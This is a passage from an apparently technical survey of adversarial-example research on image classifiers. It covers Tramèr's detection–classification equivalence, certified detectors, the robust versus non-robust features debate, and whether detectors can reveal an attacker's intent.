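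Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on MNIST, against adaptive attacks with L2 distances up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with this budget can usually replace a 3 with a real image of an 8, which no detector should reject. Yet their error rates implied a robust accuracy of at least 74%, which is impossible on its face.

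Most of the surveyed papers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their detection rates as if they held against every attack. The survey therefore shows that the reported rates are very unlikely to hold against the worst attack, though they may still be correct for the attacks tested. Carlini and Wagner had already attacked several of these detectors and found that their rates did not hold.

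The comparison also depends on how hard researchers have tried at each distance. They have mostly trained robust CIFAR-10 classifiers for L2 perturbations up to 0.5, so a classifier trained for 1.45 might score above 30% at that distance. It would need to gain 45 percentage points to match the detector by Miller and colleagues.

### The comparison in 2026

Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the records from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests classifiers with AutoAttack:

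| Dataset | Distance | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

All four records come from the same 2024 method, MeanSparse, and the ranking listed no newer models as of July 2026. Papers from 2025 and 2026 may report better results that the ranking doesn't include.

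The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr cited in 2022 had about 79% robust accuracy at a perturbation distance of 4/255. The current record is almost as high at 8/255.

These records are enough to recheck some of the detectors, because a classifier's robust accuracy can only fall as perturbations grow. The results of Lee and colleagues imply a CIFAR-10 classifier with a robust accuracy of 81% at 10/255. No ranked classifier exceeds 75.28% even at 8/255, so the claim is still beyond the record. The same reasoning applies to four other detectors:

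- A CIFAR-10 detector by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma implies 80% at 13/255, again above the record at 8/255.
- Yin and colleagues imply 90% at an L2 distance of 0.85, and the record at 0.5 is 87.28%.
- Hendrycks and Gimpel imply 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, and the record at 4/255 is 62.12%.
- A detector by Ma and Liu implies 96% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. None of the ranked CIFAR-10 classifiers gets 96% right even on clean images.

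This test is stricter than the original, because Tramèr compared the CIFAR-10 detectors only with classifiers trained without external data. About a quarter of the classifiers ranked for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 used external data.

At least one of the old comparisons has probably reversed. On ImageNet, Ma and Liu's detector implied 68% robust accuracy at 1/255, compared with 55% for the best classifier at the time. The current top-ranked classifier scores 62.12% at 4/255 and 78.80% on clean images, so it probably exceeds 68% at 1/255. The comparison for Miller and colleagues' detector remains unresolved because the ranking has no L2 results near 1.45. Tramèr's conclusion still holds for at least five of the twelve detectors, despite several years of progress on classifiers.

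Results for newer detectors tested against adaptive attacks look much more plausible. Yun and colleagues' detector scored 33.70% under the orthogonal attack at 8/255, which implies a classifier with a robust accuracy of at most about 34% at 4/255, far below what existing classifiers achieve. A CIFAR-10 detector would need to score more than 75.28% at 16/255 to imply a classifier with record robust accuracy at 8/255.

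Detectors remain attractive partly because robust classifiers make more mistakes on clean images. The CIFAR-10 classifier with the highest recorded accuracy under L-infinity attacks is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended classifier, and on ImageNet the gap is 12.2 points. An ordinary classifier with a detector attached loses only the clean images that the detector wrongly rejects.

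### Detectors with a proof

Some defences have a guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a given size, so no later attack within that size can overturn it. Tramèr could compare detectors and classifiers that have such guarantees without worrying that weak attacks had made them look more robust than they were.

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, built a certified detector for CIFAR-10. Their network has one extra class, a, for rejected inputs. An image with the correct label y is certified if, for every wrong class k and every allowed perturbation,

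max( Z_y − Z_k , Z_a − Z_k ) ≥ 0

where Z is the list of logits. In words, either the correct class or the rejection class always scores at least as high as every wrong class.

No one can check every perturbation separately, so the method computes bounds. If two pixels a and b can each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the output of a unit that computes a − b must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The method passes such ranges from layer to layer until it reaches the logits. The ranges always include every possible value, but they are often wider than necessary. If two units both compute a − b, their difference is always 0, but the method only bounds it between −0.4 and 0.4. Certification therefore fails on some images that are safe.

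Tramèr set the detector's certified accuracy beside that of a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues at half the distance:

| Detector's distance | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures are within two points of each other, as expected if the two tasks are equivalent, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only one detector and one classifier. Tramèr also points out that the theorem matters less for certified results, because extra computation can certainly improve them. Given unlimited time, one could certify any truly robust classifier by checking every perturbation.

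In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) later raised certified accuracy by giving the network several rejection classes. Training alone sent nearly all adversarial examples to a few of these classes, so they added a penalty for leaving classes unused. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by more than five points over a network with one rejection class. A slower method with tighter bounds added another one or two points for the same networks, which confirms that computation limits these results.

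The proof is valid, but so far it covers systems that few people would want to use, because both kinds of network are inaccurate on clean images. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the single-class network had a clean error of 55.6% and the multi-class network 56.4%. At a perturbation size of 8/255, projected gradient descent succeeded on 63.6% of images against the single-class network and 60.3% against the multi-class network.

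### A practical version, and the cost of rejecting

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) used the converse to build a working detector. They run a few steps of projected gradient descent on each input to an adversarially trained classifier, and reject the input if the predicted label changes.

On CIFAR-10, their best version had a robust accuracy with detection of 57.1% at 8/255 and 21.9% at 16/255 under a set of adaptive attacks. The best competing methods reached 50.0% and 15.1%. By Tramèr's theorem, the result at 8/255 implies a classifier with 57.1% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% that existing classifiers had reached.

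The detector performs worse than the converse allows mainly because it has to accept clean images. For attacks up to 8/255, the converse requires a search radius of 4/255, but Chen and colleagues used about 1.4/255, which rejected roughly 5% of the clean images that the classifier labelled correctly. A larger radius would stop more attacks but reject more clean images.

They also object to the usual measure of robust accuracy with detection, because it does not penalize rejecting a perturbed image, however small the perturbation. An earlier MNIST detector, CCAT, scored 75.5% on this measure at an L-infinity distance of 0.4 and rejected only 1.8% of clean images. But for 99.3% of the test images, it also rejected some perturbation no larger than 0.02. An attacker could therefore use almost invisible changes to stop the system from working rather than to fool it, for example by making a car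 reject a speed limit sign that it has to read.

Chen and colleagues generalise the converse to account for this drawback. On the line, suppose a clean input is at 0, the classifier's boundary is at 5, and attacks can move the input by up to 6. Rejecting everything within 3 of the boundary stops every attack, but it also rejects the input once an attacker has moved it by 2. Rejecting only inputs within 1.5 of the boundary stops the same attacks and still labels the input correctly until it has moved by 3.5. If attacks can move the input by 8, the detector has to reject everything within 3 of the boundary, so it can no longer label the input when it has moved by between 2 and 8.

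### Limits of the theorem

The classifier in Tramèr's proof may be impossible to run. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and allowing just two settings for each gives about 10⁹²⁵ candidates to search. Gradient methods can look for an input the detector accepts without trying every candidate, but they may miss one that exists. The proof still applies to any input they find, which either has the correct label or is an adversarial example that evades the detector.

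A critic could therefore accept a detector's results and argue that only the slow classifier is a breakthrough. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but fails on new ones, which suggests that robustness is limited by data rather than computation. The classifier built from a detector needs no more training data than the detector did. This argument is persuasive but not a proof, and extra computation does help on some artificial tasks.

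Evidence is mixed on whether extra computation at inference time improves robustness. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues in which none of the classifiers that did extra computation on each input did better than ordinary robust classifiers under adaptive attacks. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues in which language models resisted many kinds of attack better when they had more time to reason.

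Gluch and Goldwasser prove a related equivalence between detection and "mitigation", in which the defender may replace the model's answer with a better one. The equivalence is efficient and puts no limit on the size of the perturbation. A detector can run both the mitigator and the original model and reject the input if their labels differ, since only one label can be correct. This argument fails for models that generate text or images, where two different answers can both be valid, and Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. The mitigator in their equivalence can still reject inputs, so the result does not provide a fast way to turn a detector into a classifier that must always answer.

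Detection is also easier than classification at the same distance, and the factor of two can make the difference large. At 8/255, the certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues scored 33% and the certified detector scored 37%. Under L2, the gap could be much wider. Tramèr's best CIFAR-10 classifier scored 66% at 0.85, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2.0, so its robust accuracy at 1.7 is at most 30%. Applied to the 66% at 0.85, the converse gives a detector with 66% robust accuracy at 1.7. That detector might, however, accept and correctly label only 66% of clean images.

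The proof also needs a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. L0, L2 and L-infinity all do, and so does the LPIPS distance that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The size of the altered region, which is the usual measure of an adversarial patch, does not. If an attacker puts a 5×5 patch in one corner of a CIFAR-10 image and another in the opposite corner, each covers 25 pixels, but the smallest single patch that covers both is the whole image, or 1,024 pixels. A detector could therefore be robust against every 50-pixel patch without yielding a classifier robust against every 25-pixel patch.

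The theorem applies only to detectors that withstand every perturbation within the limit. The frequency detectors by Harder and colleagues catch nearly all ordinary projected gradient descent attacks, but that doesn't mean they can be turned into robust classifiers. The search in Tramèr's construction could easily find an input that the detector accepts and the classifier mislabels, but that projected gradient descent would never have produced. A detector can therefore be useful against attackers who run standard software, even if a robust detector is as hard to build as a robust classifier.

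## Robust and non-robust features

According to one influential theory, standard attacks work because they exploit real patterns in the data. An attack that makes a classifier label a dog "frog" adds faint patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of frogs. People don't notice these patterns, but the classifier has learned to rely on them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed this theory in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and tested it on CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

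### Definitions

Ilyas and colleagues call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature. It could measure how furry an animal looks, or the brightness of a single pixel. Suppose that there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and that f has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on ordinary images. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

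It is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker adds the worst allowed perturbation δ to each image:

average of min over δ of [ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

For example, we can measure how far each of two pixels is from mid-grey. The first is always 0.5 lighter or darker, and its direction matches the class on 90% of images. The second is only 0.01 lighter or darker, but its direction matches the class on 95%. Dividing each pixel's difference from mid-grey by its standard deviation gives two features with values of +1 and −1. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.03.

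| | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Usefulness on ordinary images | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Loss under attack | 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06 | 0.03 / 0.01 = 3 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.74 | −2.1 |

A classifier that adds the two features gives a typical image of class +1 a score of 2. The attack lowers this to 0.94 − 2 = −1.06, which flips the predicted label, although the first pixel has hardly changed. Nothing in ordinary training discourages the use of the second pixel, which predicts the class better than the first.

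*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a general rule for how much an attack lowers the usefulness of a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels. An attack of size ε lowers it by ε times the largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can make to the sum, divided by the sum's standard deviation on ordinary images. Sums that barely vary across ordinary images are therefore fragile.

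Ilyas and colleagues also work out what adversarial training does to such a classifier when each class follows a normal distribution, with averages μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier weights the pixels by Σ⁻¹μ. A pixel with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 gets a weight of 2, and one with an average of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 100. For small L2 attacks, adversarial training acts as if each variance s were

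s/2 + 1/λ + √( s/λ + s²/4 )

where 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. If 1/λ is 0.01, the weights become 1.85 and 0.9. The first pixel keeps most of its influence and the second loses almost all of it.

### Removing the fragile patterns from the training images

Nobody has a list of the features in real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select them. They built a "robust" training set as follows:

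1. Train a network adversarially against L2 perturbations of up to 0.5.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and record the activations it produces in the last hidden layer.
3. Start from another training image, chosen at random, and adjust its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produces nearly the same activations.
4. Label the result "dog".

The random starting image has nothing to do with the label. Anything in the final image that the robust network ignores should therefore be useless for predicting the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a second set in the same way, but from the activations of an ordinary network. The results on normal CIFAR-10 test images were:

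| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ordinary images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, ordinary images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images from robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images from ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

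The network in the third row was trained without attacks, yet it labelled nearly half of the images correctly under attacks of size 0.25. So the choice of training images alone can make a network more robust. This network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

Later tests with AutoAttack were less favourable under L-infinity. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robust CIFAR-10 set and measured a robust accuracy of 18.93% at an L2 distance of 0.5, close to the original result, but only 12.37% at an L-infinity distance of 4/255. The result depended heavily on random flips, crops and colour changes during training. Without them, robust accuracy under L2 fell to 8.24%.

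### Learning real classes from mislabelled attacks

The best-known experiment of Ilyas and colleagues tests whether perturbations contain information about the wrong class. They changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network would give it a target label, then relabelled the image with that target. The L2 limit on the changes was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger ImageNet images. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

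In one version, they chose each target class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every cat "deer". They trained a new network on each set and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
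| Attacked, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The fixed-target result is more surprising, because a network that learned only from the visible content would classify every dog as a frog and get almost everything wrong. To recognise real frogs, the network must have learned something from the perturbations that is also present in ordinary frog pictures. Learning a quirk of the first network that was unrelated to frogs would not have helped on the test set.

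The network did learn some of the wrong associations. It gave 16.2% of the test images the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog.

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. Attacks of this size rarely change that network's labels, so they should add few fragile patterns. With fixed targets, a network trained on the resulting images gave the correct label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%. The original result therefore depends on patterns that fool an ordinary network, not just on perturbing and relabelling images.

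Replications on CIFAR-10 confirm the effect, but its size varies. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.4% with fixed targets and 62.0% with random targets. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reports 21.9% with fixed targets and 46.8% with random targets.

The theory also offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. If a fragile pattern predicts frogs, networks trained separately on frog pictures will tend to learn it, so a perturbation that adds it will tend to fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by ResNet-50 attacks after ordinary training.

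### Information leaking through visible features and labels

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. The original team replied to each in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), suggests that in the version with random targets, the new network may have learned from robust features that the attack shifted slightly. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and that an attacker can change by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label. The attack then raises it by 0.1 in every image labeled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every image labeled "dog", and a network can learn from that small difference. With fixed targets, every dog is labeled "cat" but has a value of −0.9, so a network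 that learned from this feature would misclassify unmodified images.

Goh measured the leak by training a classifier on only ten robust linear features. It scored 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 images when trained with random targets and 6.81% when trained with fixed targets. The random-target score is a minimum, because more complex robust features could leak more. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but that is the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak could explain over a third of it. The fixed-target score is below chance, so Goh found no leak there and accepted that non-robust features probably account for most of the fixed-target result.

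*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on five collections of medical images. The new networks scored 59.24% on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Here too the targets were random, so some of this accuracy may come from leaked robust features.

Mouton and colleagues also found that relying on fragile patterns hurts a network's performance when image quality changes. On unaltered tissue images, an ordinary network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. With noise, blur and similar defects added, the ordinary network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%.

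*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to an accuracy of 63.1%, had it label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with the wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. In Wallace's view, the first network's errors reveal what it has learned, and the new network learns this from them. Ilyas's perturbations would be another way of passing on the same knowledge.

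Engstrom and colleagues reply that this supports their theory. If the first network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, the new network learns that green backgrounds go with frogs, which helps on the test set only because it is often true. Wallace also used labels that the first network had chosen, whereas in the fixed-target experiment the label depends only on the true class. Anything the new network learns from the first one in that experiment must therefore come through the perturbation.

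Goh's other comment is that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers mixtures of a useful, robust feature and a useless, non-robust one. For instance, we can add the first pixel from the earlier example to a third pixel that is always 0.01 lighter or darker at random. After rescaling, the combined feature has a usefulness of 0.57 on ordinary images and −1.6 under attack, even though all the useful information is in the robust pixel. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, but point out that such mixtures can't explain the fixed-target result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would learn to link the useful part with the wrong class.

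### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that seem to contain no information about the target class. His attack minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where L is the cross-entropy loss, f is the network under attack, t the target label and y the correct one. The fᵢ are ten other networks with the same design, trained from different random starting weights. The perturbation has to fool f while all the others keep giving the correct label.

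He compared this attack with ordinary projected gradient descent, then repeated the fixed-target experiment with each. The last two columns show how often the newly trained network gave normal test images the correct label and how often it gave them the shifted one.

| Attack | Fools f | Transfers to a new network | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
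| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

These perturbations are adversarial bugs, which exploit a quirk of one trained network. They fool that network almost every time, but a new network learns nothing about the target class from them.

One possible objection is that the second term in Nakkiran's loss rewards making a dog look more like a dog to the other networks. With fixed targets, this would strengthen the link between dogs and the label "frog", and this by itself could push accuracy below chance. Crawford and colleagues also ran the experiment with random targets, where features of the original class are unrelated to the new label. Accuracy was 11.3%, about chance, which supports Nakkiran's reading.

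He also shows that a network can be fragile when the data contain no fragile patterns. The task is to tell almost black images from almost white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 then fooled it on almost every test image. After a single pass through the data, the network had still been robust.

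Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant to claim only that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns, so fixing the bugs in a network would not make it robust. They also note that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, as their account of transfer predicts, and that a network trained on those examples does not learn to classify ordinary images.

Their reply is less convincing where they argue that networks prefer fragile patterns to visible ones. They base this on their fixed-target network, which gave the correct label more often than the shifted label (43.7% against 16.2%). Nakkiran's table shows the opposite for ordinary L-infinity attacks, with 23.7% correct and 40.4% shifted.

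Nakkiran also calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct another that has the same value on every image in the data but changes sharply between those images. This new feature is just as useful but not robust, so every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. The experiments avoid this problem because they test which patterns networks learn.

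### Whether the patterns are useful outside supervised training

The networks in these experiments all learned from labelled images. Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels, and they tried three such methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar activations for two altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing parts of an image, and diffusion models learn to remove noise.

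They trained networks with each method on the robust and non-robust image sets, then fitted a simple linear classifier to the resulting activations. To compare methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieved with ordinary images. They report the lowest of these ratios over all the methods, including supervised training:

| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
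|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

Non-robust features on Tiny-ImageNet were useful for supervised training, the method that had produced them, with a ratio of 0.645. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from a contrastive CIFAR-10 network. A new contrastive network trained on these features reached 60.02% accuracy, but a supervised one reached only 18.71%. Attacks transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

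This narrows the theory of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because their definition only requires a pattern to predict the label. The test may also underestimate how informative faint patterns are. Most of what is visible in the non-robust set comes from the random starting images, and a method that never sees the labels gains little by learning a faint pattern added to them. Accuracy could therefore be low because the network didn't learn the pattern, even if the pattern was informative. The poor transfer between training methods is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on these artificial images.

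### Fragile parts of visible patterns

Springer and colleagues asked whether the fragile patterns are accidents of how the dataset was assembled, unrelated to anything a person would recognise, or small parts of recognisable things, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A slight perturbation can imitate or erase such small parts.

To test whether robust and non-robust features are related, researchers trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, so that only non-robust features would be useful. They then tested the networks on images built from the activations of a robust network, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance.

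The networks trained with random targets got 21% to 24% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Leaked robust features could explain some of this accuracy. With fixed targets, where leakage should lower the score, accuracy was 11% to 14%. On nine ImageNet classes, where guessing gives 11%, the fixed-target networks got 22% to 24% right. So at least some fragile patterns overlap with robust ones, although the evidence from CIFAR-10 is weak.

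The overlap may also explain why attacks computed on a slightly robust network transfer better. Springer and colleagues trained networks adversarially against very small L2 perturbations of about 1/16, then computed targeted attacks on those networks. These attacks fooled ordinary networks far more often than attacks computed on an ordinary network did. A little adversarial training seems to remove the patterns that only one network uses and keep the ones that many share.

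Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain the same results by how networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. If the "frog" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, an attacker who raises each of those by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to "frog", although no single change is large. The perturbation looks like noise because it combines 50 unrelated features. On this account, networks can still learn from mislabelled attacks because the attacks activate mixtures of features that are useful in themselves.

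Gorton and Lewis tested whether networks are easier to attack when their features overlap, which is called superposition. They used small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. These networks generally became easier to attack as the overlap increased, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a real image classifier. They therefore had only indirect evidence from a ResNet-18, where a tool for separating overlapping features worked better on robust versions of the network.

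### How many attacks are bugs

Nakkiran showed that adversarial bugs exist, but not how often ordinary attacks produce them. To measure this, Crawford and colleagues built an ensemble for each network they attacked by training four more with the same design, data and method but different random starting weights. A perturbation that changes real patterns in the image should affect all five networks, while one that exploits a quirk of the attacked network should barely affect the other four.

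Their score compares the average prediction of the four networks, f̃, before and after the attack:

score = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x′) ) / ρ

JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. ρ is its average value for pairs of ordinary images, one from the original class and one from the attacker's target class. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the ensemble's prediction as much as replacing a dog with a real frog would. A score near 0 indicates a bug.

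A score below 0.05 is a strict standard. Suppose there are two classes and the ensemble gives ordinary images a 90% probability of belonging to their own class. If an attack lowers this to 80%, the score is 0.16. The score stays below 0.05 only if the probability stays above about 87%.

Crawford and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of targeted projected gradient descent and scored only the successful attacks. The table gives the percentage of these attacks that scored below 0.05 for each of three training methods. Sharpness-aware training searches for weights at which the loss stays low even if they change slightly.

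| L-infinity budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% | – |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 2.3% |

For the ordinary network, about half of the successful attacks were bugs at the smallest budget, and almost none were at 8/255. On SVHN, the share of bugs fell from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller perturbations than real patterns, and that gradient attacks tend to use real patterns once the budget is large enough.

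The attack at 1/255 is also much weaker, leaving the ordinary network with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 0.7% at 8/255. Nakkiran's attack found bugs on 98.6% of images at 8/255, so their near-absence under projected gradient descent at that size doesn't mean they are hard to find. Projected gradient descent continues after the label changes, so it may start with a bug and then add real patterns.

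### What sets bugs apart

Bugs, the attacks that don't transfer, are also less stable than ordinary attacks. Crawford and colleagues made both kinds at 16/255, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Of the ordinary attacks, 95.1% kept the target label and 4.5% reverted to the original label. Of the non-transferring attacks, 3.9% kept the target label and 85.7% reverted. Stability-test detectors check for this kind of reversal.

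The result fits with the effect of sharpness-aware training. Bugs lie in narrow, steep-sided minima of the network's loss, so a small disturbance is enough to dislodge them. Sharpness-aware training smooths out many of these minima, and at 1/255 it cut the share of bugs from 51.4% to 9.2%. Earlier researchers had suggested that it works by teaching networks more robust features, but Crawford and colleagues found that it left the fragile features as fragile as before. They measured the smallest perturbation that changes real patterns, as measured by the ensemble, and its average L2 size was 0.38 with both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 with adversarial training.

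The score also helps explain why networks trained on the robust image set are so much less robust than adversarially trained ones. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, networks trained on the robust image set had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarially trained networks. Li and colleagues had taken this gap as a sign that robust features alone can't protect a network. If bugs were responsible, most of the successful attacks should have scored close to 0, but only 6.4% scored below 0.05.

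Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had again learned non-robust features, from images that were supposed to contain none. When they used this network to build another "robust" set, the images looked much like those built with an ordinary network. This makes sense if robust features contain non-robust parts, as Springer and colleagues found. For example, a network trained in the ordinary way on a picture of a whole dog can still learn to rely on the texture of its nose.

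The ensemble score assumes that separately trained networks learn much the same patterns, and Crawford and colleagues expect this to fail for some designs and datasets. The five networks also share their training images, so those images could cause the same mistake in all five, and an attack that exploited it would appear to use a real pattern. Retraining on the attacks, as Ilyas and colleagues did, tests more directly what perturbations contain, but it tests a whole set of attacks at once and can't classify a single image.

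Crawford and colleagues also caution that the two kinds of adversarial example probably lie on a continuum. Even an attack designed to produce only bugs may alter some real patterns. Their figures show no clear dividing line. For the ordinary network at 1/255, the share of successful attacks that count as bugs rises from 23.1% with a cutoff of 0.01 to 51.4% with 0.05 and 64.3% with 0.10.

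## Whether a detector's features show intent

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) defines an example as adversarial if an adversary modified it to cause a misclassification, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A detector can't observe that intention directly. It receives only an image and perhaps a network's response to it, so a flag doesn't by itself show that someone tampered with the image. In experiments, researchers know which images are adversarial because they made them, and a detector can separate those images from the rest by anything that happens to differ between the two groups.

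### What a detection statistic may respond to

At least five explanations can account for a high detection rate, and different observations would support each one:

| What the statistic responds to | What would show it |
|---|---|
| A quirk of the dataset | The detector fails on other datasets, or once researchers remove the quirk |
| A trace of one attack program | The detector misses other attacks on the same network, but flags this program's images even when the label stays correct |
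| The classifier's proneness to error | The detector flags ordinary images that the classifier mislabels, and accepts perturbed images that it labels correctly |
| A change in non-robust features | The score rises with the perturbation's effect on separately trained networks, and stays low for adversarial bugs |
| Someone's purpose | Identical images get different scores if people submit them for different purposes |

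The black borders of MNIST digits are a dataset quirk. A detector's assumptions can also hold on one dataset and fail on another. One version of the proximity test by Yu and colleagues was ineffective on CIFAR-10 because a gradient attack took far too many steps to change the label of a clean image. The attack took so long because the network's probabilities for clean images were so extreme. Yu and colleagues add that clean images lie farther from the decision boundary on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

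Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, uses a statistic that measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. On a standard photograph of peppers, the fast gradient sign method raised it to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, and projected gradient descent raised it to about twice that value. A smooth perturbation of the same amplitude left it within 1% of the clean value. The statistic therefore responds to the roughness that particular attacks leave, and an attack that used smooth perturbations could probably evade it.

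A detector that uses only the image cannot meet the condition in the last row, because it gives identical files identical scores, and a company testing its own classifier could submit the same file as a fraudster attacking it. A score is at best indirect evidence of purpose, if images with such scores rarely arise in any other way.

### The case against reading intent from an input

Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019) doubt that intent can be measured at all. In *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, they compare inferring intent from an input's values to inferring whether the person who made the input was left-handed.

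Detectors may also do well in experiments because every successful adversarial example is misclassified by definition, while errors are rare in an ordinary test set. A detector that only recognised inputs that are hard for the classifier could therefore separate adversarial examples from ordinary test inputs. Natural errors also resemble attacks in other ways. Most lie near the decision boundary, but the classifier makes some of them with high confidence.

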